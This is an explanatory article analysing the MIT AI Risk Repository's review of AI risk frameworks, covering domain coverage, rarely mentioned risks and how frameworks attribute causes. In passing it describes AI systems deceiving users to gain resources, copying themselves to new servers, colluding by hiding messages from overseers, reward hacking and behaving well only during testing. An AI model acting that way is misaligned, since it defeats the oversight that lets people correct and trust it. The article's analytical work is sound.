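# What the MIT AI Risk Repository's review found missing from AI risk frameworks

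## What most frameworks cover, and how much each one covers

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out its own classification of the risks of AI. In August 2024 a team led by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a review of 43 such documents. The team copied the categories and subcategories of risk from them into a database, the AI Risk Repository, which then held 777 risk entries. The team's enlarged version of the review appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 and covers 74 documents and 1,725 entries. Both versions sort the entries by type of risk into seven domains, with 23 subdomains in 2024 and 24 in 2026.

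The frameworks agree fairly well on which broad kinds of risk to include. In *The AI Risk Repository*, the 2026 version of the review, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found that five of the seven domains each appear in about two thirds or more of the documents. The table shows the percentage of codable frameworks that include at least one risk from each domain. Codable frameworks are those with risks that the team could classify, which was 41 of the 43 documents in the first version and 72 of the 74 in the 2026 version. The 2024 column comes from the first version of the review and the 2026 column from the enlarged one.

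| Domain | Subdomains in 2024 | Share of documents, 2024 | Share of documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 5 | 76% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 73% | 77% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 71% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 68% | 67% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 68% | 73% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 44% | 47% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 41% | 52% |

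The one large change is in coverage of human-computer interaction, the domain that includes overreliance on AI, emotional dependence on it and loss of human autonomy. It was the least covered domain in 2024, but misinformation is now covered least. The 2026 version keeps the 43 original documents and adds 31, so the rise comes from the additions. Of the 31 new documents, 21 contain a risk of this kind, compared with 17 of the 41 original documents that the team could code. The two batches do differ, but this is not quite a trend over time, because the team added documents that people had recommended to it, and some are older than the first version of the review (one dates from 2018).

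Malicious use gained five percentage points, and the other domains moved by four or less. Each of the 72 codable documents in the 2026 version accounts for about 1.4 points, so coding three of them differently would erase any of the smaller changes. Differences of that size are plausible because a single reviewer coded each entry.

The ranking also gives domains with many subdomains more chances to be counted, because a framework counts towards a domain if it has one entry in any of that domain's subdomains. Socioeconomic and environmental harms is the clearest case. In 2024, 73% of documents covered the domain, but no more than 37% covered any one of its six subdomains. Concentration of power was at 37%, inequality and worse jobs at 34%, and the devaluation of human effort, governance failure and environmental harm at 32% each, with competition between developers far behind.

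Misinformation's figure of 44% is low partly because many risks fit more than one domain, and the coders put each entry only under the most relevant one. Deliberate disinformation campaigns belong under malicious use, in a subdomain that 41% of documents mentioned in 2024. The misinformation domain mainly covers false output that nobody intended, along with damage to the wider information ecosystem. The 44% may therefore miss frameworks that cover false content only as deliberate disinformation.

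### The subdomains found in over half the documents

Only four of the 23 subdomains reached half of the documents in 2024:

- unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, 63%
- compromise of privacy, 61%
- lack of capability or robustness, 59%
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 54%

The first three are familiar faults of ordinary machine-learning systems, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified candidates, a model that leaks personal data, or one that fails on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The fourth covers people using AI to write malware, build weapons or cause large-scale harm. In the 2026 version, most frameworks (51%) also cover a fifth subdomain, the use of AI for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

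A document counts as covering a risk whether it has one entry on it or twenty, so the share of documents doesn't measure how much each one covers the risk. Cyberattacks and weapons appeared in 54% of documents in 2024 but made up 5% of the risk entries. AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones appeared in 46% of documents but made up 8% of the entries, the same share as unfair discrimination. The frameworks that include AI systems pursuing their own goals evidently split that risk into more categories.

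AI system safety, the domain at the top of the table, appears in 76% of frameworks, but coverage of its subdomains varies more than in any other domain. Lack of capability or robustness appears in 59% of frameworks, conflict between an AI system's goals and human ones in 46%, lack of transparency in 27%, and dangerous capabilities in 20%. AI welfare is almost absent. A framework that mentions only a classifier failing on noisy images counts toward the 76% just as one devoted to loss of control does, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of frameworks deal with AI that deceives its developers or escapes their control.

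The dangerous capabilities subdomain, at 20%, covers systems that develop or acquire abilities such as deception, cyber-offence or copying themselves to new servers. It also includes weapons development, but the coders had a separate subdomain, under malicious use, for people who use AI to build weapons. Since they could put each entry in only one subdomain, the 54% for cyberattacks and weapons probably includes some of the concern about what AI could help people do. The gap between robustness and dangerous capabilities is still large, but its exact size depends on how the coders divided entries between dangerous capabilities and malicious use.

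### How many subdomains each framework covers

The typical framework looks about twice as broad when coverage is counted by domain rather than by subdomain. In 2024, the average document touched 65% of the seven domains, and five documents touched all of them. The median framework covered 7 of the 23 subdomains, with a range of 2 to 16. Of the 41 codable documents, eight covered more than half of the subdomains and ten covered four or fewer.

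The summary of the first version gives the average coverage as "7 out of 23 (34%)". Both figures are correct, but 7 divided by 23 is 30% because seven is the median and 34% is based on the mean. The 41 documents' subdomain counts add up to 319, which is about 7.8 per document, or 34% of 23. The mean is higher than the median because a few documents are very broad. The first version calls seven the median in its results and "the average" in its discussion.

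In the 2026 version, the median document covers 8 of 24 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. The 31 added documents cover about 9.3 subdomains each on average, somewhat more than the original ones. The mean across all the documents is roughly 8.4, or 35% of the 24. The average framework therefore still covers about a third of the types of risk, even after a large increase in the number of documents.

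The most subdomains covered by any one framework rose from 16 in 2024 to 20 in 2026. The broadest framework in 2024 was Gabriel and colleagues (2024), a Google DeepMind document on advanced AI assistants. The broadest in 2026 is Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), a catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI. The four subdomains it leaves out are unequal performance across groups, damage to the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare.

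Gabriel and colleagues' document was the broadest framework of 2024, but the coders recorded nothing from it under seven of the subdomains on that year's list. One of the seven was unfair discrimination, the most widely covered subdomain.

Those seven empty cells are also the source of a mistaken claim that spread through the press. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, wrote in its announcement of the review that even the most thorough framework "overlooks approximately 30% of the risks identified across all reviewed frameworks". The 30% is the share of subdomains the framework missed (7 of 23), and each subdomain is a type of risk, not one of the 777 separate risks the review identified. The same announcement later correctly gives the best coverage as 70% of the subdomains. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* makes the same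 error in reporting that the best framework mentions just 70% of the risks.

The widest framework of 2024 had no entry in 7 of 23 subdomains. For 2026 the figure is 4 of 24, or 17%. The claim that a framework covered 70% of the 777 entries cannot be literally true. Each entry is a category copied from one framework, and the 41 documents average about 19 entries each, while 70% would be more than 540. Nor can the 70% be read as the share of dangers a framework mentions in its own words, because the same danger can appear as many entries and a count of subdomains does not show how many distinct dangers there are.

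The review examined published classifications, most of them academic papers and preprints, not companies' practices. FM magazine also wrongly reported that companies, rather than frameworks, on average overlook nearly two thirds of the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues noted in 2024 that few of the classifications came from the leading AI developers, with Google DeepMind and ByteDance among the exceptions.

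### Whether a narrow framework is a deficient one

Scoring documents by how many of the 23 subdomains they cover is unfair to some of them. Ji and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, covers three subdomains, all within AI system safety. Its subject is a set of objectives for alignment, including robustness, interpretability and controllability, so risks such as the environmental harm from data centres are outside its scope. Although interpretability is one of its main objectives, the coders recorded nothing for the survey under lack of transparency or interpretability, because the review counts categories of risk rather than research goals.

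At the bottom of the 2026 range, two documents cover a single subdomain each, although the review's rules exclude documents confined to one category of risk. Coghlan and Parker (2023) classifies the ways AI can harm animals, all of which fall under the environmental harm subdomain. Hammond and colleagues (2025) covers risks from many AI systems interacting, which very few other frameworks include. These two frameworks rank lowest in the collection for breadth, but a reader interested in either subject would rank the relevant one higher.

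Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy covers 13 of the 23 subdomains even though it deals only with language models. Slattery and colleagues built their list of domains by starting from that taxonomy and adding what it lacked, much of which concerned system safety, security and failures of governance. A framework that divides the subject as Weidinger and colleagues do will therefore tend to cover more subdomains than an equally long one that divides it differently. Slattery and colleagues also expanded the list until it could hold the risks from all the frameworks together, which helps explain why no single framework covers every subdomain.

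None of this affects the review's main argument, which is about readers. MIT CSAIL reported Slattery's worry that decision-makers will consult an incomplete overview without knowing it is incomplete. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery described people who believe they have "grasped the full picture after consulting one or two sources". Even an excellent alignment survey can leave such a person unaware that AI might affect privacy or jobs. Anyone who relies on one framework will miss the risks it omits, whether the omissions were careless or deliberate.

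Individual frameworks in the review's data show this better than the averages do. Hendrycks and colleagues' *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and Sun and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) each cover six subdomains, with none in common. The catastrophic-risk overview covers disinformation, weapons, concentration of power, competition between developers, governance failure and misaligned goals, while the assessment of Chinese models covers discrimination, toxic content, privacy, security vulnerabilities, false information and robustness.

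It is less clear how often people rely on only one framework. Slattery and colleagues point to risk policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that address a narrow set of risks, but a company may keep such a policy narrow on purpose, and the review did not study how anyone uses the frameworks it collected. A second source can also help more than the interview suggests. The frameworks by Gabriel and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues (2023) together cover 20 of the 23 subdomains, leaving out only competition between developers, lack of transparency and AI welfare. But that is about the best pair a reader could choose, and they would need something like the review's table to find it.

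## The risks that few frameworks mention

Even the best pair of frameworks leaves out AI welfare and competition between developers. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues named both as underexplored, along with damage to the information ecosystem. AI welfare made up less than 1% of the risk entries in the first version of the repository, and the other two made up 1% each. No framework covered more than one of the three, and 30 of the 41 codable frameworks covered none of them.

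Other subdomains were nearly as rare. In the 2026 version, a subdomain is among the least mentioned if 20% of documents or fewer include it. By that standard, unequal performance across groups and dangerous capabilities were also rare in 2024, when each appeared in eight of the 41 documents. The 2026 version also adds multi-agent risks as a subdomain. The table shows how many documents the coders marked for each of the six subdomains, next to the percentages that Slattery and colleagues published for 2026.

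| Subdomain | Documents, 2024 (of 41) | Documents, 2026 (of 72) | Published share of documents, 2026 | Share of risks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 1 | 2 | 3% | under 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | not on the list | 5 | 7% | 3% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 5 | 12 | 16% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 8 | 12 | 16% | 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 | 14 | 21% | 1% |
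| Dangerous capabilities | 8 | 19 | 26% | 5% |

The 21% for competitive dynamics looks like a mistake, since 14 of 72 is 19%. (The other shares match their counts to within a point.) An intermediate edition from 2025 correctly gave 21%, because 13 of its 63 codable documents (out of 65 in total) covered the subject, and the authors probably carried that number over. At 19%, competitive dynamics would meet the 2026 version's own standard for a rarely mentioned risk, but the authors leave it off their list.

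### AI welfare and rights

This subdomain concerns possible harm to AI systems that might be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain. Slattery and colleagues warn that people might treat a sentient system as if it were not sentient, by accident or on purpose. They expect it to get harder to tell which systems are sentient as the technology advances.

In the first version, only Meek and colleagues (2016) had a category for AI welfare. Theirs is one of the two oldest documents in the collection, so none of the 39 codable frameworks from later years mentioned the subject. The 2026 version adds only one more that does, Uuk and colleagues (2025). Risto Uuk is also an author of the review and already knew its list, so this addition is weak evidence that interest is spreading.

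The database also had very few entries on AI welfare. The 65-document edition breaks them down by cause, and every percentage is a third or two thirds, which is consistent with three entries out of the 1,612 in the database at the time.

### Pollution of the information ecosystem

Slattery and colleagues use this heading for damage to what a society knows in common, rather than for a false statement that misleads one user. In their account, AI systems learn from people's behaviour which content they respond to, and can personalise it more closely than older recommendation algorithms did. People then see mostly what agrees with their beliefs, and different groups end up with different ideas of what is true or important. Cheap AI-generated content, such as clickbait, also makes people distrust information and institutions in general. Together, these effects make it harder to discuss shared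 problems like climate change or public health.

By 2024, five frameworks had covered this: Hogenhout (2021), Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2023), Weidinger and colleagues (2023) and Gabriel and colleagues (2024). The last two come from Google DeepMind.

### Competitive dynamics

The five frameworks behind the 2024 count all discuss the risk that companies or states in a race will release AI systems before they are safe. McLean and colleagues (2023), a review of the risks of artificial general intelligence, says companies might cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Steimers and Schneider (2022) adds that the risks of immature systems are hard to identify and evaluate. Critch and Russell (2023) compares AI developers to the fossil fuel industry, which profits while other people bear the costs. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) and Wirtz and colleagues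 (2022) also cover military arms races, in which a state might let AI systems run cyberattacks or drone swarms on their own.

Of the rarely mentioned risks, competition has gained the most coverage. Nine of the 31 documents added since 2024 cover it (29%), compared with five of the original 41 (12%). Seven of the added documents (23%) cover the information ecosystem, compared with five of the originals (12%). Five of the added documents cover both subjects. Uuk and colleagues' framework is the only one in the collection that covers competition, the information ecosystem and AI welfare.

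But most frameworks that mention these subjects cover them only briefly. The percentages in the 65-document edition imply about 19 entries on competition, from 13 frameworks, and about 18 on the information ecosystem, from 10. That average of fewer than two entries per framework explains how the share of documents mentioning these subjects could rise while their share of all risks stayed at 1%.

### Whether every rare subdomain is a gap

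Unequal performance across groups now appears in 12 documents and accounts for 1% of risks, the same as the information ecosystem, but Slattery and colleagues did not name it among their underexplored risks. It covers systems that work less well for some people than for others, such as a language model that performs poorly in languages that were rare in its training data. It is closely related to unfair discrimination, the most widely covered subdomain, and if the review had combined the two, there would be no visible gap. How rare a risk looks therefore depends partly on how finely the review divides its subject.

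The risk category "dangerous capabilities" is no longer rare by the 20% standard. Eleven of the 31 additions include it, raising its share from 20% to 26%.

### Multi-agent risks, the new subdomain

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact autonomously, even if each system is safe on its own. Slattery and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. Systems that share a goal can fail to coordinate. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. Systems with different goals can come into conflict, for instance over resources. Systems can also collude, by fixing prices or by hiding messages to each other in ordinary text that an equally capable overseer doesn't notice.

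The description draws on Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation published on 19 February 2025. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, places the new subdomain in the update that brought the collection to 65 documents, and the version history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) dates that update to April 2025. Burges Salmon attributes the change to recent research on how AI agents interact. The team had already announced in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it would revise its definitions during 2025 as new frameworks came in. Hammond and colleagues' report probably prompted the new subdomain, since the team creates a category when entries don't fit the existing ones.

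This history shows that the review can detect a neglected risk only if at least one framework has described it. In 2024 its list had no row for multi-agent risks, so nobody could have found that gap in its tables. AI welfare showed up as a gap that year only because one document, by Meek and colleagues, had mentioned it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed risks that their sources missed. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the team gave a similar warning at the launch about emerging risks and risks specific to one field.

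The 7% for multi-agent risks may be somewhat low, because the team may not have moved older entries into the new column when they added it. None of the original documents has a mark there, and their marks across all subdomains still add up to 319, the same total as before the column existed. It is also possible that none of these documents covered multi-agent risks, although Slattery and colleagues name one of them, by Gabriel and colleagues, as one of two documents that explore AI agents.

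Multi-agent risks account for 3% of risks and competition for 1%, although only five documents cover multi-agent risks and 14 cover competition. In the 65-document edition, the percentages imply about 46 entries on multi-agent risks from three documents. All the coded entries from Hammond and colleagues' report are on multi-agent risks, and it probably supplied most of the 46. A single specialised framework can evidently have a large effect on a subdomain's share of risks.

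### How the review's rules lower the counts

Slattery and colleagues exclude documents confined to one category of risk. They added this rule after they had registered their protocol, the written plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule makes sense for a review of broad frameworks, but it excludes the documents most likely to cover a neglected risk in depth. Long and colleagues' *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which the 2026 version cites, would be ineligible even if it set out a full classification, because AI welfare is its only subject.

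AI welfare's share of risks, under 1%, could change a lot with the addition of a single document. If the team had made the same exception for a detailed framework on AI welfare as it did for Hammond and colleagues' report, the share of documents mentioning AI welfare would have risen from 3% to about 4%, but the share of risks could have risen to the 3% that multi-agent risks have now. The number of frameworks that mention AI welfare, two of 72, is a safer figure to cite.

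Another rule that the team added after registering its plan excludes documents that focus on sources of risk or on how to assess it. This matters for competition because a race between companies harms nobody directly but makes them more likely to release a harmful system. Authors who classify harms may discuss racing at length without giving it a category, and the review would record nothing. The rule wasn't absolute here either, since one of the five papers behind the 2024 count is Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*.

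The coders also had to put each entry in only one subdomain, and the review's own descriptions show where this could have hidden a risk that a paper mentioned. Slattery and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) for the point that organisations may hand control to AI systems to stay competitive. But they cite it under loss of human agency, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper has no mark for competitive dynamics. They also cite Wirtz and colleagues (2022) on automated censorship and on control over public opinion and political debate. Both affect a society's shared knowledge, but the coders marked that document under disinformation and influence at scale, not under the information ecosystem.

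For the information ecosystem, the effect has a rough upper limit. In 2024, 17 frameworks had an entry on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and 13 of those had none on the information ecosystem. If all 13 had described damage to shared knowledge in those entries, the true share of documents covering this risk would have been 44% instead of 12%. That is very unlikely, because the same subdomain also covers surveillance, but a handful of such cases would double the 12%.

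The boundary between competition and governance failure is just as blurred. Slattery and colleagues count it as governance failure when developers release poorly designed systems because no law gives them a reason to take safety seriously, which is close to cutting corners in a race. Four of the five frameworks that covered competition in 2024 also had a separate entry on governance failure, but others may have merged the two.

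Entries about AI welfare could not have been coded under a similar category in this way, so the coding rule can't explain why the subject is so rare. The exclusion rule explains why specialised work on AI welfare is missing, but not why 70 of 72 broad frameworks leave it out.

### Government documents and recorded incidents

Some documents added since 2024 come from governments or draw on records of real events, so they offer a rough check on whether the same risks are missing outside academic writing. Four come from government bodies. The coders found entries on competition and the information ecosystem in the 2024 framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. A 2023 paper by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers the information ecosystem and dangerous capabilities, and one by the Government Office for Science covers only dangerous capabilities.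 The 2024 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* have no entries in any of the six subdomains in the table. None of these documents mentions AI welfare or multi-agent risks.

This is a small sample of documents that list risks rather than set laws, so it is poor evidence of what governments regulate. It suggests that official lists mention AI welfare and multi-agent risks about as rarely as academic ones do, but have begun to include competition and the information ecosystem.

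Two other additions are based on incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, Li and colleagues (2025) built their taxonomy from 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie (2024) built theirs from 135 incidents with chatbots. Li and colleagues' taxonomy covers the information ecosystem and unequal performance, but not competition, AI welfare, multi-agent risks or dangerous capabilities, and Stanley and Lettie's covers none of these six risks.

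Incident records will tend to miss these risks whether or not they are serious, because an incident report needs an event and someone who noticed the harm. If a company skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch, the report will describe the failure that follows but probably not the race. And nobody can report the mistreatment of a sentient AI system without knowing that the system is sentient.

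### The case for closing the gaps

Slattery and colleagues say that several areas seem underexplored "relative to the wider literature and their importance". The comparison with the wider literature implies that research on these risks exists outside the frameworks, and the work by Long and colleagues and by Hammond and colleagues confirms this. But little of this specialised research has reached the general lists that a newcomer or a policymaker would consult.

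The second part, about importance, has less support. Neil Thompson, another of the review's authors, told ITPro that if everyone concentrates on one type of risk "while overlooking others of similar importance", people should notice and address it. That is reasonable, but the database has no information on how likely or severe any risk is, as the review notes. It shows that 14 frameworks mention competition and 43 mention cyberattacks and weapons, but not whether the two are of similar importance.

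Each neglected risk needs its own argument, and the authors sketch some. They argue that people could harm sentient AI systems without realising it. They also argue that a competitive race weakens the incentive to make any system safe, so neglecting competition could make many of the other risks worse. Developers who test one system at a time won't see multi-agent failures, which appear only when several systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) calls for safety research to extend beyond single systems for this reason.

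## Whether people or AI systems are named as the cause, and when

The review also classifies each risk by its stated cause, using a second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues adapted from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on the ways AI could become dangerous. The taxonomy has three parts. Entity is who or what causes the risk through a decision or action, intent is whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option for entries that are unclear or fit more than one answer.

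| | Share of risks, 2024 | Share of risks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity:** AI | 51% | 42% |
| Human | 34% | 38% |
| Other | 15% | 20% |
| **Intent:** intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Other | about 28% | 30% |
| **Timing:** pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Other | about 25% | 25% |

In 2024, framework authors attributed half of the risks to AI systems and a third to people. The gap between them has since shrunk from 17 percentage points to four. The 2026 version still says that "a majority" of the risks are due to AI, but AI's share is 42%, which is the largest of any group but less than half. The figures for timing changed less, and post-deployment entries still outnumber pre-deployment ones by almost five to one.

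Pre-deployment risks look much less neglected when one counts documents instead of entries. In 2024, 54% of documents named at least one pre-deployment risk and 90% named at least one post-deployment risk. The marks for each document in the 2026 version put those figures at 61% and 94% of the 72 codable documents. (The published summary gives 46 of 74 documents, or 59%, for pre-deployment risks. But 46 of 74 is 62%, and the marks add up to 44 documents.)

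Most frameworks mention pre-deployment risks, but only briefly. The 44 documents that include such risks have about four entries on them each, while the 68 that include post-deployment risks have 13 or 14. Of the 72 documents, 69 include at least one risk caused by AI, and 63 include at least one caused by people.

### The most common combinations

In 2024 the most common combination, at 18% of entries, was an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment, as when a chatbot gives someone wrong medical advice. People causing harm on purpose after deployment, such as scammers who clone a voice, made up 17%. By 2026 the order had reversed, with the human combination at 18% and the AI one at 14%. The one-point gap in 2024 could have been due to rounding, but the gap in 2026 was about 60 entries.

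About two thirds of the entries in the 2026 version fit neither description. In 9% of them, an AI system causes harm after deployment, but the intent isn't clearly stated. Another 8% are labeled "other" for entity, intent and timing, so the database doesn't specify what causes them.

Slattery and colleagues define harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. By this definition, an AI system that deceives its users to gain money or computing power causes harm intentionally, whether or not it has intentions in the ordinary sense. Entries in which an AI system intentionally causes harm after deployment make up 5% of the total.

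### What the added entries imply

The published percentages combine old and new entries, so they understate how much the new ones differ from the old. The team had coded about 668 of the 777 entries in the first version and 1,480 of the 1,725 in the 2026 version, which leaves about 812 new coded entries. If the old codes did not change, multiplying each version's percentages by its total and subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives the number of new entries that name each cause.

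| Entity | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2026 | Difference | Share of the 812 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 341 | 622 | 281 | 35% |
| Human | 227 | 562 | 335 | 41% |
| Other | 100 | 296 | 196 | 24% |

The new entries name people as the cause more often than AI systems (41% versus 35%), the reverse of the original entries. Each published percentage could be off by up to half a point, or about three entries in 2024 and seven in 2026. The shares in the last column could therefore be off by about 1.3 points, which is too little to close the gap.

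By the same method, about 15% of the new entries describe risks that occur before deployment and 60% describe risks that occur after it. Of all the new entries, 19% describe people causing harm on purpose after deployment, and 11% describe AI systems causing harm unintentionally after deployment.

The assumption about the old codes seems reasonable. In the 2026 version, 54% of the original documents are still marked as having a pre-deployment risk and 90% as having a post-deployment one, the same as in 2024. This is a coarse check, since the team could have recoded many entries without changing which kinds of risk each document included.

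A few long documents can account for much of the change in how risks are attributed, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have changed their minds about who is to blame. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the April 2025 update added nine frameworks and about 600 entries, more than half of the growth since 2024. In the edition that followed, 41% of risks were already attributed to AI and 39% to people.

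A document's subject also affects the totals. One of the added documents, Marchal et al. (2024), classifies the ways people misuse generative AI, and the coders found only intentional, human-caused risks in it. Adding documents on other subjects could have moved the totals the other way. For example, two thirds of the entries on multi-agent risks name AI systems as the cause.

### How attribution follows the type of risk

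In the first version, frameworks attributed 94% of entries on false information to AI, 92% of those on concentration of power to people, and 87% of those on fraud to people. The 2026 figures are lower, at 87%, 69% and 81%, but the pattern is the same. The table gives the 2026 figures for these and ten other subdomains. It leaves out the "other" codes, so the percentages for people and AI do not add up to 100.

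| Subdomain | AI | Human | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 90% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| False or misleading information | 87% | 4% | 4% | 75% |
| Toxic content | 84% | 9% | 5% | 84% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 74% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 71% | 13% | 16% | 61% |
| Compromise of privacy | 60% | 26% | 13% | 56% |
| Environmental harm | 46% | 29% | 15% | 38% |
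| Inequality and worse jobs | 33% | 46% | 11% | 74% |
| Loss of human agency | 24% | 26% | 0% | 67% |
| Governance failure | 17% | 55% | 40% | 28% |
| Concentration of power | 6% | 69% | 4% | 49% |
| Security vulnerabilities | 5% | 78% | 23% | 58% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 6% | 81% | 0% | 94% |

Some of this pattern follows from how the review defines its subdomains. The fraud subdomain covers people using AI to gain an advantage over others, so one would not expect most of its entries to name an AI system as the cause. The false information subdomain excludes cases where people spread lies on purpose. The overall split between AI and people therefore depends heavily on how many categories frameworks devote to each type of risk.

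Many of the 38% of entries attributed to people concern criminals, propagandists and hackers. Malicious use and attacks on AI systems together account for nearly half of the entries attributed to people. The Causal Taxonomy has no separate codes for developers, users and attackers, so the 38% does not measure how often authors blame the companies that build AI.

The even split on intent, 35% each way, likewise averages over subdomains that differ widely. Frameworks present between 82% and 89% of the entries in each malicious-use subdomain as intentional, and 78% of those on unfair discrimination as unintentional. Entries on concentration of power do divide evenly, with 35% intentional, 33% unintentional and 31% other. A company might set out to dominate a market, or might end up dominating it because few others can afford the computing power, and frameworks differ in which of these they emphasise.

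The review also attributes 67% of AI welfare risks to people, but that is just two of the three entries.

### What it means to name AI as the cause

The coders followed each author's wording and avoided inferring anything beyond it. This keeps the coders' own theories of AI risk out of the data, but the Entity figures therefore measure how authors phrase risks rather than what causes the harm.

A hiring tool that rejects qualified women can be described as "the model discriminates against women", which names an AI system as the cause, or as "developers train the model on biased hiring records", which names people. Slattery and colleagues' description of discrimination stresses that people program AI systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it. Yet 71% of the entries on discrimination are coded as caused by AI, and only 13% as caused by humans.

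The definition of AI as a cause requires a decision or action by the AI system, which makes it harder to apply to environmental harm. This harm comes mostly from the electricity, water and metals used to train and run models. People decide to build data centres, not language models, but AI is still the most common cause coded in this subdomain, at 46% of entries. In such cases, the code seems to mean little more than that AI was the grammatical subject of the sentence.

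The team's draft taxonomy had a category called "cause", which the coders replaced with "actor" because they found it hard to tell where a cause began and ended. "Actor" later became "Entity". The change made coding easier, but anyone who wants to use the results to assign responsibility still faces the same difficulty.

Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from interaction between people and AI systems. Overreliance, for example, takes both a system that sounds trustworthy and a person who trusts it too much. The entries on overreliance are split accordingly, with 45% naming people as the cause, 23% naming AI and 32% coded as "other". The coding rules place entries that clearly name both under "other", together with entries that are too vague to code or that name some third cause. Since "other" makes up 20% of all entries, the database could show joint causation in at most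 that share, though the true number of jointly caused risks could be far higher.

The codes are still useful for finding relevant entries. Someone designing safeguards against fraud can look for entries in which a person acts on purpose, and someone testing a model for unprompted toxic output can look for those in which the AI system is the cause. But the totals of 42% and 38% are poor evidence of whether AI or its makers deserve more of the blame.

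### Before and after deployment

Misaligned goals were the exception on timing in 2024, with 28% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals coded as before deployment, 20% as after it, and 52% as unclear or covering both. In the 2026 version, more of these entries are coded as after deployment (33%) than before it (18%), and 48% are coded as "other". Governance failure is now the only subdomain in which pre-deployment is the most common code, at 40%.

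The large "other" share for misaligned goals makes sense because such a risk can develop both before and after release. A system may acquire the wrong goal during training, for instance by learning to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it. It may then behave well during testing and pursue that goal only after release. One author might describe the flaw in training and another the harm that follows, so the coders would record different timings for the same danger.

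Discrimination can also start in the training data and cause harm after release, but authors mostly describe the later harm, and 61% of the entries on discrimination are post-deployment. A developer who looks only at pre-deployment entries will miss most of them, even though the time to fix the training data is before release.

Yampolskiy's paper doesn't define "deployment", so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, and not only developers, are using the product. If an unreleased model deletes important files while writing code for the team that built it, the accident is pre-deployment by this definition, even though the model was doing real work and did real damage. The same accident would be post-deployment if it happened with a customer's copy after release.

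The 13% for pre-deployment risks should therefore include harm during testing and harm from developers' own use of a model, as well as mistakes in design and training. That makes the figure look even smaller. A coder could still have classified an entry about internal use as post-deployment, because the review's short description of that category refers to a model that has been "trained and deployed" and does not mention end users.

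Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that development is continuous. A company may retrain a model after release, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards, and each change can introduce a new fault. Such faults don't fit clearly before or after deployment. Some entries under "other" reflect this overlap, including those on energy use, which begins with training and continues as long as people use the model.

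Part of the imbalance is also a matter of definition, because the public generally can't misuse a system before it is deployed. Around nine in ten entries in the three malicious-use subdomains are post-deployment. These subdomains account for about 16% of all entries and almost a quarter of post-deployment ones. Excluding them would reduce the imbalance, but post-deployment entries would still outnumber pre-deployment ones by more than three to one.

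Slattery and colleagues warn that so much attention to deployed systems could lead people to neglect risks that arise during development. They add that nobody knows the right balance, and the database can't show what it is without data on severity. Incident records don't show this either. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of reported incidents as pre-deployment, but outsiders are much less likely to hear about an accident inside a company than one that affects its customers.
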